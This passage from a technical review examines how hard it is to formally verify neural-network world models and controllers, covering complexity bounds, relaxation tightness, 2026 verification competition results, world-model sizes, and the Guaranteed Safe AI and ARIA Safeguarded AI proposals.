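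Horizon and dimension also multiply each other's effects. If one step magnifies differences by up to 1.2, ten steps can magnify them by up to 6.2. The boxes must then be 6.2 times narrower in every direction, so in six dimensions the model needs about 56,000 times as many boxes as one that doesn't magnify differences.

### When a low input dimension helps

A layer with 100 ReLUs has 2¹⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, but few of them can occur if the input has only two dimensions. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 5,051 regions. With ten input dimensions, the limit is about 19 trillion regions.

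Froese and colleagues describe an exact algorithm that lists these regions layer by layer and solves a linear program in each. With d inputs and up to n neurons in each of h hidden layers, its running time grows roughly as

n^(h × d).

For a fixed number of layers and a fixed input dimension d, this running time is polynomial in the width n. Fixing only one of them still leaves the growth in the other. Froese and colleagues also show that the algorithm is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which assumes that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Under a standard assumption, they rule out running times such as 2ᵈ × n, in which the dimension doesn't appear in the exponent of n. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ × n is about a million operations, while nᵈ is 10³⁰.

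Unrolling a model increases h, the number of hidden layers. For a dynamics network with three hidden layers of 96 units and a starting set that varies in two directions, the formula gives about 800 billion for one step. For ten steps, which have 30 hidden layers, it gives about 10¹¹⁹. That is much less than the 10⁸⁶⁷ on-off patterns of 2,880 ReLUs, but no computer could work through either number of cases.

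In this formula, d counts the inputs that can vary, which may be fewer than the latent variables. A flat two-dimensional set of starting states has d = 2 even in a 192-dimensional latent space. Disturbances remove this advantage by adding inputs. If every step can add a separate error to each of 24 latent variables, a ten-step proof has 240 extra inputs. Entesari and colleagues observe that splitting inputs works well in low dimensions and splitting ReLUs can be more efficient in high ones, but both become inefficient for large problems.

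### Why cheap bounds are not enough

CROWN and the triangle relaxation avoid listing regions by replacing each ReLU with a simpler convex shape that contains its graph. The triangle is the tightest such shape for a single ReLU when only the range of its input is known, so to get a tighter result, the verifier must split cases or consider several neurons together. Soltanalian cites Salman and colleagues (2019) as finding that such relaxations have a built-in limit on tightness.

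The 3-SAT network shows how severe this limit can be. For each term, the upper edge of the triangle is half the term's value, so the three ReLUs can add as much as the average value of the terms. After the subtraction, the relaxed total for a clause is the smaller of that average and ⅓. Setting every input to ½ gives every clause an average of ½, so every clause reaches ⅓. The relaxed maximum is therefore m/3 for every formula, even an unsatisfiable one, and gives no information about whether the formula is satisfiable.

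One of Soltanalian's test formulas has three variables and eight clauses, one for every combination of "A" or "not A", "B" or "not B", and "C" or "not C". Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the true maximum is 7/3, but the relaxation gives an upper bound of 8/3. Splitting the range of one variable at ½ leaves the bound at 8/3 in both halves. Splitting a second variable lowers it to 7/3 in all four branches. In larger formulas, the verifier may need to split many variables before the bound improves, and each of these splits doubles the number of branches.

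Verifiers can tighten their bounds before splitting by relaxing several neurons jointly or by adding constraints called cutting planes. But a polynomial-time relaxation that was exact for every ReLU network could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, every polynomial-time relaxation must therefore be loose for some networks.

Experiments show the same tradeoff between speed and precision. Akinwande and colleagues compared ways of relaxing a car's equations of motion in CLIPPER, their branch-and-bound tool. Relaxing the sine, cosine and product separately produced a set 3.3 times smaller in volume after 15 steps than relaxing each combined expression as a whole, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. Splitting increased the computation time even more. On a benchmark for controlling a rigid body's attitude, CLIPPER proved safety in 3.5 seconds but took 2,619 seconds to compute a tighter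 final set with 96 pieces.

The looseness also builds up over time, partly through the wrapping effect. In Shen and Chou's long-horizon test, even with the learned controllers, the tubes' median excess volume grew about tenfold when the horizon was five times as long.

### What makes real problems easier

Worst-case theorems describe the hardest networks of a given size, and a trained network may be much easier to verify. The car benchmark's controller has 500 ReLUs, but only seven were unstable in CLIPPER's first pass, which leaves at most 128 on-off patterns instead of 2⁵⁰⁰. CLIPPER never had to split a ReLU on any problem in this set, because most of the looseness came from the equations of motion. This is encouraging for small controllers, but it is weaker evidence about latent world models, where a neural network replaces those equations.

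CLIPPER's running times also do not follow a simple exponential curve. Over 20 steps, it computed sets for a pendulum with two state variables in 0.2 seconds and for an airplane with 12 in 14.6 seconds. The airplane has six times as many variables and took 73 times as long, whereas a grid with ten cells per axis would have 10 billion times as many cells. Both specifications are false, so these times cover only the computation of the sets. For a quadrotor that also has 12 variables but runs for 50 steps, CLIPPER reached no conclusion. These results cannot separate the effects of dimension and horizon, because the systems also have different equations and controllers, and no experiment in the paper varies dimension or horizon alone.

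The two navigation benchmarks come closer to a controlled comparison. They have the same robot, starting set, horizon and network architecture, but one controller had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Adversarial training cut verification time from 865 to 106 seconds with CLIPPER and from 265 to 7 seconds with CORA, making verification 8 to 36 times faster without shrinking the network. This is only one pair of controllers, but the result agrees with those of Wu and colleagues and of Shen and Chou, who trained directly for tighter bounds.

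Low sensitivity helps most when the closed loop is contracting, meaning that trajectories move closer together over time. If each step shrinks differences to at most 0.9 times their size, ten steps shrink them to at most about 0.35 times their original size, and in six dimensions the verifier needs about 560 times fewer boxes than for a model that preserves differences. Contraction can also allow the verifier to prove safety for unlimited time. If the computed set at some step fits inside the set from an earlier step, all later states stay within sets the verifier has already computed, so the system is always safe if those sets and all earlier ones are safe.

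Measuring sensitivity exactly is hard. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating a Lipschitz constant to within any fixed factor is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. But a verifier needs only an upper bound, which Entesari and colleagues compute in advance with a semidefinite program and reuse for every box. The proof remains sound if the bound is loose, though it requires more splitting.

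Knowledge about the system can replace much of the search. CLIPPER also settled 1,116 of the 3,868 braking cells that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. A short physics calculation settled 1,105 of these, and bounding the networks settled the other 11. The car in this model slows down even when the controller doesn't brake, so from 10 metres per second it always stops within about 20 metres. If the obstacle is farther away, the car is safe whatever the network does. Monotonicity provides a similar shortcut, which let Alavi and colleagues certify systems with thousands of variables. Latent variables usually have no physical meaning, so neither shortcut is readily available for them.

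Designers can also choose latent dynamics that are easy to verify. A Koopman model, named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman, trains the encoder so that the latent state follows a linear rule:

z(t+1) = Az(t) + Bu(t),

where u is the action and A and B are fixed matrices. Sometimes one extra variable is enough to make a nonlinear system linear. Suppose the next x is 0.9x and the next y is 0.5y + x². With w = x² as a third latent variable, the next y is 0.5y + w and the next w is 0.81w, so all three rules are linear.

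For a fixed plan, any number of linear steps combine into one linear step, so the whole rollout is a single piece rather than the millions that the tent map produces. The verifier can propagate a zonotope exactly, without splitting it or adding generators, and the work grows only in proportion to the horizon.

However, many systems have no exact linear form with a finite number of variables. If the next x is x − 0.1x², predicting x requires x², predicting x² requires x³ and x⁴, and the list never ends. A practical model has to cut the list off, and the resulting error needs a bound like any other prediction error. The encoder also remains nonlinear, so translating the starting states and the unsafe set into latent space is no easier than before. If a ReLU policy chooses the actions instead of a fixed plan, the closed loop is piecewise linear again, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially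 with the horizon.

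## The size of verified systems and of the world models in use

The largest network in VNN-COMP 2026, the competition for neural-network verifiers, has 138 million parameters, more than some world models have. Most of the competition's problems concern a single pass through a network, often over a very small set of inputs. Verifiers can handle only much smaller systems when a network is applied repeatedly to its own outputs, so verification is further from practical use than the size of that network suggests.

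### Results from the two competitions

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 tools on 24 main benchmarks containing 3,373 problems. Alpha-beta-CROWN won, settling 94 per cent of the problems with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition has grown since 2025, when it had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). But many of the 2026 problems are easy. A deliberately minimal tool, which looks for a counterexample and then tries CROWN without any splitting, settled 1,551 of them.

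The 138-million-parameter network is an image classifier, and its problems range from changing one pixel to slightly changing all 150,528 colour values. Another benchmark has image generators with up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs. The benchmarks that most resemble a world model are much smaller. One concerns the stability of a controller for a quadrotor whose dynamics are represented by a small ReLU network, and the whole problem has 275 parameters and six inputs. Another involves checking whether a safety certificate, similar to a barrier function, holds throughout the state space. Its systems have two to six state variables, and its networks 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

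The neural-control category of ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition for verifiers of physical systems, tests these tools on closed-loop systems. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on the same 12 benchmarks as in 2025. JuliaReach was much faster on several benchmarks than the year before, but all four tools solved essentially the same problems as in 2025. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons, and known equations describe the motion in every benchmark.

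The hardest system verified was a quadrotor with 12 state variables, over 50 control steps. CORA took 33 seconds to prove that the quadrotor reaches its target height and stays there, although its result on the same system had been inconclusive in the tests of CLIPPER. CORA's developers tuned its settings for each ARCH-COMP benchmark, which may explain the difference. CROWN-Reach, a tool built on alpha-beta-CROWN, needed 3,466 seconds and 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only after its developers made the starting ranges 100 times narrower.

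Two systems with just four state variables were harder. In the cart-and-pole task, the controller makes 500 decisions, one every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds. CORA verified the task only after shrinking each starting range to 40 per cent of its width, which leaves 2.6 per cent of the original volume. No tool verified the docking spacecraft, whose speed limit depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear specification, since the controller and the equations of motion are fairly simple.

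### Verified systems beside current world models

The table lists some of the largest or longest results for each type of method. "In the model" means the guarantee does not cover prediction errors.

| System | State variables | Networks | Horizon | Guarantee | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, known equations (CORA) | 12 | controller with 192 hidden neurons | 50 steps | proof | 33 seconds |
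| Six quadrotors (Shen and Chou) | 72 | apparently none in the dynamics | 100 steps | sound reachable tube | 0.2 seconds |
| Lane following (Wu and colleagues) | 3 | dynamics with 16 ReLUs, plus a policy | 80 steps | proof in the model | 1.2 seconds per training round at 20 steps |
| Vehicle (Wei and Liu) | 4 | dynamics with 200 ReLUs | 1 step | exact constraint in the model, from one state | 0.84 seconds per action |
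| Noisy system (Adams and colleagues) | 5 | 500 hidden neurons for each action | no limit | limits on probability in the model | 2 hours |
| Robot with range sensor (Reed and colleagues) | 26, compressed to 2 | neural controller, seen only through samples | no limit | proof with high confidence, given smoothness assumptions | 104 minutes |
| Oscillators (Alavi and colleagues) | 13,659 | neural barrier | no limit | proof, monotone systems only | simulator queries grow in proportion to state variables |
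| Braking by camera (Akinwande and colleagues) | 2 | renderer with 28,591 parameters, plus a controller | 238 steps | proof for the renderer, 82% of cells settled | 550 GPU-hours |
| Moving a cube (Nath and colleagues) | 24 latent | dynamics with 1,024 hidden neurons | one short plan | statistical, on doubtful assumptions | 0.36 seconds per action |

Every system in this table that is large in one respect is small in another or has a special structure. The 13,659-variable system is monotone, and the 26 measurements depend on only two coordinates. No system in the table with learned dynamics combines a large network, a long horizon and a proof.

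World models in use are much larger than the systems that have been verified. LeWorldModel, with about 15 million parameters, is small by current standards. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) plans in a learned latent space and adds a learned estimate of the value beyond the end of the plan. V-JEPA 2 (Meta, 2025) learns from video, and a version for robots predicts the effects of actions. Genie (Google DeepMind, 2024) generates interactive scenes from images.

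| World model | Published size, parameters | Parts that are hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 15 million | attention |
| TD-MPC2 | up to 317 million | layer normalisation |
| Dreamer 3 | 12 to 400 million | recurrent memory, sampled codes |
| V-JEPA 2, robot version | 1 billion in the encoder, 300 million in the predictor | attention, layer normalisation |
| Dreamer 4 | about 2 billion | attention, repeated denoising |
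| Genie | 11 billion | attention, sampled image codes |

These sizes date from 2026 for LeWorldModel and from 2024 and 2025 for the others, so the largest models now in use are probably bigger. The dynamics network on which Shen and Chou timed their tubes has three hidden layers of 96 units, or roughly 20,000 parameters. LeWorldModel's predictor alone is about 500 times as large. Parameter count is only a rough guide to the difficulty of verification, which also depends on how many inputs vary. This too makes world models harder to verify, since their latent states have dozens to thousands of coordinates.

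### Parts of a world model that resist verifiers

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different places in an image or different moments in time. The network computes a score s for each item, converts the scores to weights a, and uses these to average the items' values v:

a(j) = exp(s(j)) / (exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(K))), output = a(1)v(1) + … + a(K)v(K).

Softmax converts attention scores into weights that sum to 1. Each score is a product of two computed vectors, so a verifier has to bound that product, then the softmax, then the product of the weights and the values. Suppose there are two items, each with a score between −1 and 1 and a value of exactly 10. Each weight then lies between about 0.12 and 0.88. The output is always 10 because the weights sum to 1, but a verifier that bounds each weight separately gets a range of 2.4 to 17.6.

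*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) avoids this error by optimising the weighted average directly over the ranges of the scores. The exact extremes lie at corners, where every score is at one end of its range. In the example, every corner gives 10. The method still treats the scores as independent and ignores their connection to the values. According to the paper, tighter bounds would have to recover such information. There is a lot to recover, because with 256 patches per image, as in the world model for the Skittles robot, full attention computes 65,536 scores per head in each layer.

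The competition's vision transformers show how far verifiers have progressed. They have two or three layers, three attention heads and at most 76,000 parameters, and the verifier has 100 seconds to check changes of up to 1/255 in each colour value. Their designers removed layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. If a layer has only two values and they differ, the results are always 1 and −1, and they swap when the smaller value overtakes the larger. Real networks add a small constant to the divisor, which makes the swap steep but continuous. If a verifier's box includes states where the values are nearly equal, the divisor can be close to zero and the bounds become very wide.

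*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers much larger transformers, including the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2, but its method is not sound. It checks whether the model's prediction stays the same in a small neighbourhood of an input. Its error estimates need a safety multiplier, chosen by experiment. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 removed the wrong certificates found in tests, but it lowered the share of inputs certified at one radius from 54 to 40 per cent. A world model would need a sound version of this check over many steps.

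A recurrent memory causes two difficulties. The first is that many such memories use gates, which mix the old memory h with a new candidate c:

new memory = (1 − u)·h + u·c, with u between 0 and 1.

If h and c are both 1, the result is 1, but bounding the two terms separately gives a range of 0 to 2, and the error carries into the next step. The second problem is defining the starting set. Memory depends on everything the agent has seen, so a proof that begins in the middle of a task must cover every memory that a permitted history could produce. A box around one measurement cannot describe that set. Transformers that keep a window of past frames have the same problem.

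When a world model samples its codes, it can predict many futures instead of one. A code of 32 variables with 32 possible values each can take about 10⁴⁸ forms. All of them are possible in Dreamer 3, and a finite abstraction with a node for each code would be far too large to build.

Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in several passes through a large network. Dreamer 4 uses four passes per frame, so a 16-frame prediction takes 64 passes, and the noise adds new inputs at every frame. The GAN proofs in the braking task avoided most of this difficulty by confining four noise inputs to a tiny range, but a diffusion model may have thousands of noise inputs. If the planner works entirely in latent space, verification can leave out a decoder that only produces images, but it still has to cover denoising in the dynamics model.

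Removing these parts would make verification easier but might make the model worse. More generally, Manganaris and colleagues argue that the complexity that makes learned robot policies useful also limits confidence in them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the dispute about it

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose using proofs about models of the world to govern powerful AI in general. Their programme has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI affects its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. The model could be a neural network, a program or a set of equations.

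The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, began Safeguarded AI, a programme along these lines, in 2024. It originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals against such proofs. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a planned competition for teams to train specialised AI for this work. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably gain the necessary skills anyway.

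Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser. The new director, Nora Ammann, set out the revised plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved £18 million to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the programme ends in 2027. Ammann also concedes that finding a direct proof for a neural network that controls a power grid may be intractable. The plan is to have AI search for neural certificates, such as barrier functions, which are easier to check than to find.

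Critics doubt that the first two parts can be built for the situations that matter most. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. A warehouse model can include forklifts but omit a wet floor. If an AI can talk to people, its world model would have to predict how they respond.

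One reply is that a model can be much easier to get right than the policy it is used to check. For example, learning the rules of chess is far easier than learning to play well, and a proof that a chess program can't lose within ten moves needs only the rules. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and stop the system when they disagree, and Ammann includes such monitoring in the programme. Monitoring works well if the disagreement appears before the harm and stopping is safe, which is true in chess but not always in flight.

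The chess argument is weaker for latent planners. The planner chooses its actions with the same network that the proof relies on, so the search can find the model's mistakes and the proof will contain the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that evaluating a policy with a world model is more valuable when the model is independent of the policy. Verifying with a separately trained model would help, as long as the two models don't make the same errors.

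Specifying harm is difficult in a different way, because data can't determine what people ought to accept. One option Ammann gives is to limit the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. That avoids listing everything good about the world, but an AI that could prevent a blackout and doesn't would satisfy the limit. Ammann treats the choice of acceptable risk as partly a social question and proposes ways for the people affected to deliberate about it. The difficulty is much smaller for narrow systems. "Keep the gripper below 9 centimetres" completely specifies one hazard, and engineers already write many requirements like it.

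The critics seem right about open-ended AI, at least for now, and the programme's change of direction supports them. Their arguments don't rule out proofs for machines with a few well-understood hazards, where the obstacles are the size of the networks and the model's error.

### Learning the model and the proof together

In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange proposes involving the verifier before the world model is finished. The agent would keep estimating how far its model can be trusted in each region and pass this estimate to the verifier and the planner. The paper's example is a delivery robot that finds a shortcut through a warehouse. Its model predicts that the route is safe because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. The verifier would mark the route as uncertified until the robot had more data.

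For unfamiliar situations, a language model would write a small world model as a program in the language of a probabilistic model checker. The checker would look for inconsistencies and violations, and the language model would revise the program. This avoids verifying a large network, since model checkers are designed for such programs. But the program could still describe the warehouse incorrectly, so prediction error remains a concern.

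The proposal is a research agenda, and its main components are not ready. Delgrange notes that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and assume a fixed distribution of data, but the states an agent visits change as it learns. The best-understood methods for accepting only safe policy updates need a lot of data and work mainly on small, discrete problems. In Delgrange and colleagues' experiments on composing policies, the measured errors were too large to guarantee anything.

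### Whether AI-written proofs would help

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make software proofs much cheaper. He explains that writing proofs suits language models because a small, trusted checker rejects every invalid proof, so the model can make mistakes and try again.

Neural networks are harder to verify than conventional programs. A programmer who writes a sorting routine knows why it should work, and a proof can follow that reasoning in a few general steps that cover every input. A trained network has millions of weights and usually no known explanation of why it works. Its proof may have to go through a huge number of cases and can't always be shortened. If every safe ReLU network had a short proof that a computer could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt. Individual networks may still have short proofs, especially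 if their designers trained them with that aim.

Interactive theorem provers, the programs in which people and AI write such proofs, are also unsuitable at present because they were not built to hold large networks. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down in one may crash the prover, and that the PyTorch library has more than 3,500 types of operator, each of which would need a formal definition. The practical arrangement is to have a specialised verifier do the search and a proof checker examine its result.

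Desmartin, Isac and colleagues built such a proof checker for Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. For each branch of the search, Marabou supplies multipliers that make the constraints add up to a contradiction. For example, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 0 and −x − y ≥ −1 add up to 0 ≥ 1, so no solution exists. Checking each contradiction takes only arithmetic, but the proof needs one for every branch, so it grows with the number of branches.

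Such checks would be useful because verifiers have bugs. In VNN-COMP 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers can test a claimed counterexample by running the network, but have no comparable test for a claim of safety. Ladner and colleagues list proofs for such claims as a long-term goal.

AI already helps to build verifiers. Two people used the coding agent Claude Code for two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in the competition. It settled only 56 fewer problems than alpha-beta-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers. Most of its techniques were already known, so it mainly shows that AI can reduce the engineering work. AI may also find tighter relaxations or better ways to train verifiable networks.

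AI could probably help verify world models most by searching for barrier functions and designing latent dynamics that have short proofs. Bounding the model's prediction error would still require measurements of the real system.
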